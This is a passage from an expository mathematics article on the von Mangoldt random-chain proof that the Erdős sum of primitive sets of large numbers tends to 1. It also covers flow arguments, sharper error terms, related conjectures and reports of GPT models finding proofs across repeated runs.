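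u · ζ(1 + u) = (1/Γ(u)) ∫ x^(u−1) e^(−x) · x/(1 − e^(−x)) dx, with x running from 0 to infinity.

The right side is the average of x/(1 − e^(−x)) when x is a random number with the gamma distribution of shape u. Increasing u has the same effect on this distribution as adding an independent positive random number to x. Since x/(1 − e^(−x)) increases with x, its average increases with u. Alexeev and colleagues use the same method to prove a slightly stronger inequality, with (log 2)/(2^u − 1) in place of 1/u.

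### Computing the total starting mass

All the mass starts at numbers that are at least x and ends at 1, so it steps from a number that is at least x to one below x exactly once. We can therefore calculate B by adding up the mass that makes this step, without evaluating each starting mass.

A number m from x to X has mass 1/(m log m) and passes on the fraction Λ(q)/log m to m/q. Write m = nq, where n < x is the number on which the mass lands. Dropping the condition m ≤ X can only increase the total, so

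B ≤ Σ (1/n) · (Σ Λ(q)/(q log²(nq))).

The outer sum runs over all n < x. The inner sum runs over all q that are at least 2 and at least x/n.

Let y be the larger of 2 and x/n. Then ny is at least x, and the estimate from Mertens' theorem shows that the inner sum is at most 1/log x + O(1/log² x). The sum of 1/n over n < x is log x + O(1). Multiplying gives

B ≤ (log x + O(1)) · (1/log x + O(1/log² x)) = 1 + O(1/log x).

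Hence f(A) ≤ 1 + O(1/log x) for every finite primitive set A of numbers at least x. If A is infinite, f(A) is the limit of the sums over its members up to X. The bound does not depend on X, so it also holds for infinite sets, which completes the proof.

The constant is 1 because the factor log x from the sum of 1/n cancels the factor 1/log x from Mertens' theorem. The proof does not use Mertens' product theorem, the source of e^γ in the earlier bounds.

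### The same argument as a flow

We can also do without the random process and the inequality for the zeta function. Draw an arrow from every multiple nq to n, and assign it a flow of

Λ(q)/(nq log²(nq)).

The total flow out of n is exactly 1/(n log n) by the identity for Λ, and the flow into n is 1/(n log n) + O(1/(n log² n)) by Mertens' theorem.

Let A be a finite primitive set of numbers that are at least x, and let D be the set of all numbers that are at least x and divide some member of A. For example, if A = {12, 18} and x = 5, then D = {6, 9, 12, 18}.

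No arrow inside D ends at a member a of A. Such an arrow would start at a proper multiple of a that divides some member of A, so a would properly divide that member, which is impossible because A is primitive. All the flow into members of A therefore comes from outside D, and it is at least f(A) − O(1/log x).

An arrow that leaves D must end below x, because if a divisor of a member of D is at least x, it is also in D. So the flow out of D is at most the total flow from numbers that are at least x to numbers below x. The calculation for B shows that this total is at most 1 + O(1/log x).

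Within D, the flows in and out of each number nearly balance. The discrepancies add up to at most a constant times the sum of 1/(n log² n) over n ≥ x, which is O(1/log x). The flow into D therefore exceeds the flow out by at most O(1/log x), which again gives f(A) ≤ 1 + O(1/log x).

### Why Λ works so well

The published summary of the model's reasoning never mentions the von Mangoldt function Λ, so it does not explain why the model chose it. According to a comment on Bloom's site, the model considered random divisibility chains early on, abandoned them for a while, looked for counterexamples, and then came back to them.

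There is a simple way to arrive at it in retrospect. Suppose that the process moves from n to n/q with probability proportional to some fixed weight w(q), where w(1) = 0. The probability is then w(q)/C(n), where C(n) is the sum of w over the divisors of n. If every multiple nq has mass 1/(nq log(nq)), the number n receives

(1/n) · Σ w(q)/(q log(nq) C(nq)), taken over all q > 1.

The prime factors of n affect this expression only through C(nq). If C(m) = log m for every m, the amount that n receives depends only on the size of n. This condition determines w. For a prime p, it gives w(p) = log p. For the square of a prime, w(p²) = log p² − log p = log p. For a product such as 6, w(6) = log 6 − log 2 − log 3 = 0. Continuing in this way gives w = Λ.

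A perhaps more natural process removes one prime at a time, moving from n to n/p with probability v_p(n) · log p/log n, where v_p(n) is the number of times that p divides n. These probabilities also add up to 1. From 12, it moves to 6 with probability 0.558 and to 4 with probability 0.442. Unlike the von Mangoldt chain, it never skips a set N_k, because each step removes exactly one prime factor.

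But the amount that n receives now depends on its prime factors, because the step from np to n has probability (v_p(n) + 1) · log p/log(np). In the extreme case n = 2^k, the step from 2n to n has probability 1, so n receives 1/(2n log(2n)) from 2n alone. Its other multiples supply nearly 1/(n log n), so the total is about 1.5 times the intended 1/(n log n).

One can try to avoid this by replacing 1/(n log n) with a weight that the process preserves exactly. For the von Mangoldt chain, Will Sawin and Barreto independently found that the weight

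ν(n) = ∫ (log n/(ζ(s) n^s)) ds, with s running from 1 to infinity,

has this property. Near s = 1, 1/ζ(s) is close to s − 1, so ν(n) is close to 1/(n log n) for every large n, whatever its prime factors are. The process can also run upwards, from n to nq with probability

(ν(nq)/ν(n)) · Λ(q)/log(nq).

These probabilities add up to 1 because the process preserves ν. If ν(1) = 1, an upward chain that starts at 1 passes through each n with probability ν(n), so the sum of ν(a) over any primitive set is at most 1. This gives another proof of the theorem.

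Participants in the discussion on Bloom's site found an explicit weight for the single-prime process too, with exp(−P(s)) instead of 1/ζ(s) and an additional factor of 1/v_p(n)! for each prime p. For large n, this weight is about

(1.371/(n log n)) · ∏ 1/v_p(n)!, taken over the primes p that divide n.

The constant is e^(c'), where c' = 0.3157 comes from calculating the limit of f(N_k). The sum of this weight over a primitive set is again at most 1, and for each N_k it is exactly 1. But the weight is a poor substitute for 1/(n log n) when n has repeated prime factors. If n is a large squarefree number, the weight is 1.371 times 1/(n log n). If n is 8 times an odd squarefree number, it is only 0.229 times 1/(n log n). For a set of numbers of this second kind, the inequality gives an upper bound of about 4.4 on the Erdős sum.

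This is an obstacle to using the explicit weight, but the single-prime process itself can still work. Large numbers rarely have many repeated prime factors, so the process nearly preserves 1/(n log n) for typical n. For exceptions such as 2^k, the formula for b(n) can give a negative value, which we can replace by 0. This only adds mass. The amount added at n is at most

(1/(n log² n)) · Σ v_p(n) · (log p)/p, taken over the primes p that divide n.

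The average of this sum over all integers is finite, so the added mass for all n ≥ x is O(1/log x). Using Λ avoids this extra estimate.

### A sharper error term

Nat Sothanaphan, using GPT, analysed a variant of the proof and obtained the sharper bound

f(A) ≤ 1 + γ/log x + O(1/log² x).

The upward chain with the weight ν gives the same bound with 2γ in place of γ, according to Alexeev and colleagues.

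We can also derive the constant γ by splitting each starting mass b(n) into two parts. The first is the mass that would still have to start at n if there were no cutoff. The second is the mass n would have received from multiples beyond X.

For the first part, we need a more accurate estimate of the integral in the inequality for the zeta function. Since ζ(1 + u) = 1/u + γ + O(u) for small u,

−ζ'(1 + u)/ζ(1 + u) = 1/u − γ + O(u).

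Multiplying by u · n^(−u) and integrating gives 1/log n − γ/log² n + O(1/log³ n). Without a cutoff, n would therefore fall short of 1/(n log n) by

γ/(n log² n) + O(1/(n log³ n)).

Adding this over all n ≥ x gives γ/log x + O(1/log² x).

The second part, summed over all n from x to X, is at most the mass that would cross from above X to numbers up to X. The earlier calculation, with X in place of x, shows that this mass is at most 1 + O(1/log X). As X tends to infinity, the O(1/log X) term vanishes, which leaves the bound 1 + γ/log x + O(1/log² x).

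Almost all the starting mass belongs to the second part. When X is much larger than x, most numbers n in the range have a starting mass close to 1/(n log X). The proof therefore amounts to choosing a random number n up to X, with probability roughly proportional to 1/n, and following the von Mangoldt chain down from it. The term γ/log x compensates for the small shortfall along the way.

For x = 10^6, γ/log x is about 0.042, and for x = 10^100 it is about 0.0025. Nobody has determined how quickly M(x) − 1 tends to 0. Alexeev and colleagues expect the error can be reduced further, perhaps with unproved assumptions such as the Riemann hypothesis. They suspect the von Mangoldt chain is not the best tool for this because it can jump over a primitive set, for example by moving from 12 directly to 3 and missing both 4 and 6.

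## What the proof showed about earlier methods and related conjectures

The von Mangoldt chain usually, but not always, removes a number's largest prime factor first. Erdős's 1935 argument corresponds to a process that always does. Alexeev and colleagues show that applying the 2026 method to this process gives Erdős's bound of e^γ instead of 1.

### The 1935 argument as a chain

This older process, the Mertens chain, moves from n to n/P(n), where P(n) is again the largest prime factor of n, with no randomness.

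To get a bound from this process, we need a weight that it preserves. The density d(L_n) = (1/n) · ∏ (1 − 1/r), with the product over the primes r < P(n), is such a weight. The numbers that move to n in one step are np for the primes p ≥ P(n), so n receives

(1/n) · Σ (1/p) · ∏ (1 − 1/r), where the sum runs over the primes p ≥ P(n) and the product over the primes r < p.

Each term of the sum is the product of 1 − 1/r over r < p minus the same product over r ≤ p, so the sum telescopes. Since these products tend to 0, n receives exactly d(L_n).

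We can now run the process upwards from 1, moving from n to np with probability d(L_np)/d(L_n). The first step leads to 2 with probability 1/2, to 3 with probability 1/6 and to 5 with probability 1/15, which are the densities of the integers with these least prime factors. The chain passes through each n with probability d(L_n). It meets a primitive set at most once, so the sum of d(L_a) over the members a of the set is at most 1, which is Erdős's inequality.

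The upward von Mangoldt chain visits a large number n with probability close to 1/(n log n), while the Mertens chain visits it with probability close to 1/(e^γ n log P(n)) when P(n) is large. Because P(n) can be as large as n, the Mertens probability is only guaranteed to be at least about 1/(e^γ n log n), which gives f(A) ≤ e^γ + o(1).

Using the mass 1/(n log n) with the Mertens chain does not help. By the prime number theorem, a number n with a large P(n) would then receive about

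(1/(n log n)) · log(1 + log n/log P(n)).

| Largest prime factor of n | Mass received, as a multiple of 1/(n log n) |
|---|---|
| close to n | 0.69 |
| n^(1/2) | 1.10 |
| n^(1/3) | 1.39 |
| n^(1/5) | 1.79 |
| n^(1/10) | 2.40 |

Numbers with a small largest prime factor receive too much, and numbers close to a prime receive too little. Tao's blog post describes this as a growing bias towards numbers whose largest prime factor is smaller than expected. With the von Mangoldt chain, the multiple is 1 + O(1/log n) for every n.

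The Mertens chain also leaves out many cases of divisibility. From 6 it goes to 2 and never to 3, even though 3 divides 6, whereas the von Mangoldt chain goes from 6 to 3 with probability 0.387. The sets that every Mertens path meets at most once are exactly the L-primitive sets, for which Lichtman had already shown that e^γ is the correct limit. Therefore, no choice of starting masses for the Mertens chain could have given a better bound.

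### Paths and primitive sets

If #1196 is true, a proof by random paths must exist, where the paths are divisibility chains. Tao's post derives this from linear programming duality and a theorem that Richard Stanley published in 1986. For any finite set of integers with given weights, the largest total weight of a primitive subset equals the smallest total mass that can be placed on paths so that the paths through each n carry at least the weight of n. Duality does not construct the paths, though, or guarantee that a simple rule for each step will generate them.

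Combinatorialists had used random paths of this kind for decades. One such path starts at a product of N distinct primes and removes its prime factors one at a time, choosing uniformly among those that remain. It passes through each divisor with k prime factors with probability 1/C(N, k), where C(N, k) is the number of such divisors. For a primitive set of divisors, these probabilities add up to at most 1. Since C(N, k) is largest for the middle values of k, the set has at most C(N, N/2) members (with N/2 rounded down if N is odd). This is Sperner's theorem, which Behrend used in 1935. The proof goes back to David Lubell's 1966 paper, two years before the Debrecen colloquium.

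### Explanations for the delay

Tao told Scientific American that the people who had worked on the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one", and that the problem was perhaps easier than expected. In the discussion on Bloom's site, he first described the wrong turn as switching from the discrete problem to a continuous one.

Another participant objected that the older arguments were already discrete. Erdős sorted integers into disjoint sets, and Lichtman built on that. Gorodetsky and colleagues did use integrals to estimate f(N_k), but their estimate is more accurate than anything the new method gives for those sets. The participant thought the older approach was too discrete, because it partitioned the integers instead of working with functions on them, such as probabilities or flows.

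Tao then revised his account, writing that earlier work had mainly tracked a number's size and its largest prime factor, whereas the new proofs involve all its prime factors. Lichtman agreed. He had hoped to account for all the prime factors in the limit by extending his 2022 method to the k largest, and he compared the new proof to cutting a "Gordian knot".

The revised account fits the mathematics well. The Mertens chain loses a factor of e^γ because it always removes the largest prime, and considering the second largest had lowered the bound to 1.399. But this does not explain why nobody tried a different chain. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) quotes Lichtman's comparison with a chess opening that players had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention". The old approach was also still producing results, including the proof of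 the primitive set conjecture in 2022, so specialists had little reason to abandon it.

Some press accounts misleadingly blame probability theory instead. Castelvecchi reports, citing online commenters, that earlier attempts began by translating the problem into probability, while GPT kept the original language. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) attributes the probabilistic framing to Erdős himself. But the question in the Debrecen survey does not mention probability, and the proofs of 1935 and 2022 compare densities of disjoint sets. One can read a density as the probability that a random integer belongs to a set, but the 2026 paper, which uses a random process, is far more explicitly probabilistic than those proofs.

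### Ten further runs

A single success is weak evidence of how hard a problem is for a language model. Tao pointed out that people were making thousands of runs on Erdős problems and mostly reporting the successes. He suggested running the model on #1196 again without internet access and publishing every result. Arb Research then shared ten runs in which it had asked GPT-5.4 Pro not to search the internet.

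Eight of the ten runs produced a proof. Tao commented that the other two rated the conjecture plausible, and a later comment, based on information from Gavin Leech of Arb Research, lists runs 1 and 8 as the ones without a proof. Run 1 lasted 65 minutes. Run 8 stopped after 2 minutes and 11 seconds, and Leech thought it might have hit a bug, but it produced the longest answer of the ten.

The successful runs took 37 to 68 minutes, and about 55 on average. The original run took about 80 minutes to find its proof. Eight successes in ten runs are statistically compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent.

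Almost all the runs looked for a random divisibility chain that passes through each number with a suitable probability, and many called this the "Lubell method". Several reached the inequality Σ ν(a) ≤ 1, where ν is the weight that the von Mangoldt chain preserves exactly. None of them highlighted the von Mangoldt chain.

Runs 4 and 7 built the chain from random clocks. Alexeev and colleagues develop this idea into what they call the *zeta process*. For each prime p, take an infinite row of independent random numbers, each at least s with probability p^(−s). For a given s > 1, count the numbers in the row before the first one smaller than s. Let Z_s be the integer in which each prime p has this count as its exponent. Then Z_s equals n with probability 1/(ζ(s)n^s). As s decreases towards 1, the exponents can only grow, so the successive values of Z_s form a divisibility chain.

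If we let s increase instead, the process is the von Mangoldt chain. Suppose Z_s = n and p divides n exactly v times. Each of the first v numbers in the row for p falls below the rising threshold at rate log p. If the ith number does so first, the exponent drops from v to i − 1, which removes the factor p^(v−i+1). Each of the powers p, p², ..., p^v is therefore removed at rate log p. Adding over all primes gives a total rate of log n, so the next step removes a given prime power q dividing n with probability Λ(q)/log n. The probability that the process visits n is the integral of log n/(ζ(s)n^s) over s > 1, which is ν(n).

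Tao had earlier suggested that the AI was "lucky" to find the one approach that worked. After reading the ten runs, he concluded that several natural approaches make the problem quite tractable. The Erdős problems that remain open are typically less tractable. The benchmark *FrontierMath Erdos* contains 68 of them, selected from 652 for their interest and difficulty. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two (3 percent), and four other AI models solved none. Problem #1196 had resisted specialists for decades, but it was unusually accessible to anyone who started from the combinatorics of chains.

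### One method for several conjectures

The new method also works for several related conjectures, with changes to the process or the weight. Suppose that a downward process and a weight w have the property that no number receives more than its own weight from its multiples. We can then reverse the process, moving from n to nq with probability

(w(nq)/w(n)) · (the probability of the downward step from nq to n).

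If these probabilities add up to less than 1, the upward path ends at n with the remaining probability. Each number at which the downward process stops gets a starting mass equal to its weight. Every other n receives from each n/q a mass of w(n) times the probability of the downward step from n to n/q. These downward probabilities add up to 1, so by induction mass w(n) passes through every n. The total weight of a primitive set is therefore at most the total starting mass.

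| Result | Downward process | Stops at | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive set conjecture (#164) | von Mangoldt chain, with a change for prime powers | the primes | 1/(n log n) |
| 2 is Erdős-strong | von Mangoldt chain | 1 | 1/(n log 2n) |
| Odd Banks–Martin conjecture | removes one prime at a time | N_k(Q) | 1/(n log n) |
| Chain conjecture (#1217) | von Mangoldt chain | 1 | ν(n) |

GPT-5.4 Pro found the first proof of #1217 on its own, as it had for #1196. For the primitive set conjecture, the human authors contributed the downward chain and the main inequalities. An early version of GPT-5.5 Pro helped with the odd Banks–Martin conjecture.

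### The primitive set conjecture and the prime 2

To prove the primitive set conjecture, we want every downward path to stop at a prime. The von Mangoldt chain can skip the primes only by moving from a prime power p^k directly to 1, which it does with probability 1/k. Alexeev and colleagues redirect this step to p. From 8, for example, the new process moves to 4 with probability 1/3 and to 2 with probability 2/3.

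Each prime p now receives extra mass, equal to its own weight times

1/(4p) + 1/(9p²) + 1/(16p³) + ...

For p = 2, the extra mass is 0.164 of the weight. The number 2 previously received at most 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... = 0.645 of its weight, by the sharper inequality for the zeta function with (log 2)/(2^u − 1) in place of 1/u. The new total is at most 0.81 of the weight, which is still less than the full weight. For larger primes, the extra mass is at most 1/(4(p − 1)) of the weight, which is less than the same inequality leaves unused.

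The upward process therefore starts with mass 1/(p log p) at each prime p, and f(A) ≤ f(N_1) follows for every primitive set A. Unlike Lichtman's proof, this one requires neither Mertens' product theorem nor a computer check of the first 10^8 odd primes.

For the claim that 2 is Erdős-strong, write a primitive set of even numbers as the doubles of the members of a primitive set A', which may be {1}. The claim then becomes

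Σ 1/(n log 2n) ≤ 1/log 2, taken over all members n of A'.

The von Mangoldt chain needs no change here. We only have to check that n receives at most 1/(n log 2n) when each m has weight 1/(m log 2m), which means that

Σ Λ(q)/(q log(nq) log(2nq)) ≤ 1/log 2n.

To do so, use the identity

1/(log m · log 2m) = (1/log 2) · ∫ (1 − 2^(−r)) m^(−r) dr, with r running from 0 to infinity.

We put m = nq and sum over q. The sum of Λ(q)/q^(1+r) is at most (log 2)/(2^r − 1). Since (1 − 2^(−r))/(2^r − 1) = 2^(−r), this leaves the integral of (2n)^(−r) over r, which equals 1/log(2n).

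Starting with mass 1/log 2 at 1 proves that the Erdős sum of a primitive set of even numbers is at most 1/(2 log 2), or about 0.7213. Lichtman's method had only given a bound just below 0.80. A modified argument shows that the odd primes are Erdős-strong too, which gives another proof of the primitive set conjecture.

### The odd Banks–Martin conjecture

Here every downward path must stop in N_k(Q), where Q is a set of odd primes. The von Mangoldt chain can jump over N_k(Q), such as from 27 to 3 when k = 2. Removing one prime at a time prevents such jumps, but if the probabilities are proportional to v_p(n) · log p, numbers with many repeated small factors can receive too much weight.

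Alexeev and colleagues correct this by making small primes more likely to go. Their process moves from n to n/p with probability

v_p(n) · β_p · log p/λ(n), where β_p = p/(p − 2)

and λ(n) is the sum of v_p(n) · β_p · log p over the primes p dividing n. The factor β_p is 3 for p = 3, 5/3 for p = 5, and close to 1 for large p. From 45 = 3 · 3 · 5, the process removes a 3 with probability 0.71, compared with 0.58 without these factors.

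To see why the factor p/(p − 2) works, write L for log n and λ for λ(n). In the step from np to n, the exponent of p in np is v_p(n) + 1. We can therefore split what n receives into two parts, one from the terms v_p(n) and one from the 1s. As a share of the weight of n, the first part is at most

(1/λ) · Σ v_p(n) · β_p · (log p)/p = (λ − L)/(2λ) = 1/2 − L/(2λ),

because β_p/p = 1/(p − 2) = (β_p − 1)/2. For the second part, they prove that

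Σ (log p)/((p − 2)p^u) ≤ 1/u, taken over all odd primes p, for every u > 0,

with interval arithmetic for the last step. This limits the second part to 1/2 + L/(2λ). The two bounds add up to exactly 1.

For p = 2 the factor β_p is infinite, so the method fails just where the unrestricted conjecture is false. (Tao's post states the theorem for numbers with "at most" k prime factors, but it should be "at least". With "at most", the odd primes would be a counterexample for k = 2.)

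The theorem implies that the sums over N_k(Q) never increase with k. Padhi proved in *Monotonicity of Erdős sums* (November 2026) that they strictly decrease at every step when Q is the set of all odd primes. When the prime 2 is included, f(N_k) increases at every step from k = 6 on, as Gorodetsky and colleagues had expected. Padhi combined estimates for large k with rigorous interval computations for smaller k.

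The prime 2 reverses the direction because of its factor in the generating function ∏ (1 − z/p^s)^(−1), where the coefficient of z^k is the sum of n^(−s) over N_k. Once a power of the zeta function is separated off, the corrections of size about 2^(−k) depend on the behavior at s = 1 and z = 2. The factor for p = 2 has a pole there, which produces the extra k² in the formula for f(N_k). For odd numbers the nearest pole is at z = 3, so the value at z = 2 is finite and no k² factor appears. Padhi also proved that the sums eventually decrease for any set of odd primes where the sum of (log p)/p over the omitted primes is finite.

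For a primitive set A of large odd numbers, the proof of #1196 directly gives a bound close to 1/2 for f(A). Every divisor of an odd number is odd, so the mass that crosses below x lands only on odd numbers. The sum of 1/n over odd n < x is about (log x)/2, so f(A) ≤ 1/2 + O(1/log x).

### Infinite chains

For problem #1217, let A be a set with upper log log density Δ > 0. We need an infinite divisibility chain in A that has about Δ log log y terms up to y, for infinitely many y. Splitting A into primitive layers gives long finite chains, but these need not combine into a single infinite chain.

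The upward von Mangoldt chain avoids this difficulty because a single random path covers every scale. The path starts at 1, never ends, and passes through n with probability ν(n), which is close to 1/(n log n). There are therefore arbitrarily large y for which the expected number of members of A up to y on the path is about Δ log log y.

The average alone is not enough, because for each y a small share of the paths might contain nearly all these terms. If that share changed with y, no single path would need to have enough terms for infinitely many y. To exclude this, Alexeev and colleagues bound the average of the square of the number of terms up to y. A path that passes through n has at most Ω(n) terms before n, since each step adds at least one prime factor. The average of the square is thus at most a constant times the sum of Ω(n)ν(n) over n ≤ y, which is O((log log y)²). So, with positive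 probability, a path has at least (Δ − o(1)) log log y terms in A for infinitely many y. Deleting the terms of such a path that lie outside A gives the required chain.

### Where the method stops

Przemek Chojecki, using GPT-5.4, applied similar ideas to problem #858, which concerns sets of integers up to N in which b/a has a prime factor of at most a whenever one member a divides another member b. These are the looser layers that Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi used in 1966. The integers between √N and N form such a set, and their reciprocals sum to about (1/2) log N. Chojecki found that the maximum sum for such a set is about 0.618 log N.

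The method is less precise about the size of the error in #1196. The leading error term in the best known upper bound is γ/log x, while f(N_k) differs from 1 only by order k²/2^k. For x = 2^20, the smallest member of N_20, γ/log x is 0.042 and f(N_20) is only 0.000015 below 1. Since f(N_20) is below 1, it does not show how far the sum for a primitive set can exceed 1.

A participant in the discussion on Bloom's site explained that if an upward chain passes through n with probability ν(n), the bound depends on the smallest value of n log n · ν(n) for n ≥ x. A better chain would have to raise this minimum. Visiting most numbers often enough is not sufficient, because a primitive set might consist of the few that the chain visits too rarely.

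Alexeev and colleagues also used an upward random walk to reprove an inequality of Ahlswede, Khachatrian and Sárközy. The inequality bounds the sum of 1/a over the members of a primitive set between y/x and y by a constant times log x/√(log log x). For y = x this is Behrend's theorem of 1935, but they could not recover the sharp constant 1/√(2π) that Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi found in 1967.

The analogous question for real numbers, problem #143, remains open. The question is whether the sum of 1/(α log α) converges when no member of the set lies within distance 1 of a multiple of another. Alexeev and colleagues know of no ordering of the real numbers that could replace divisibility. Being close to a multiple is not transitive. If β is within 1 of a multiple of α, and δ is within 1 of rβ for an integer r, then δ may be as far as r + 1 from the corresponding multiple of α. A path made of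 such steps could therefore meet the set more than once, and the starting mass would no longer bound the sum.
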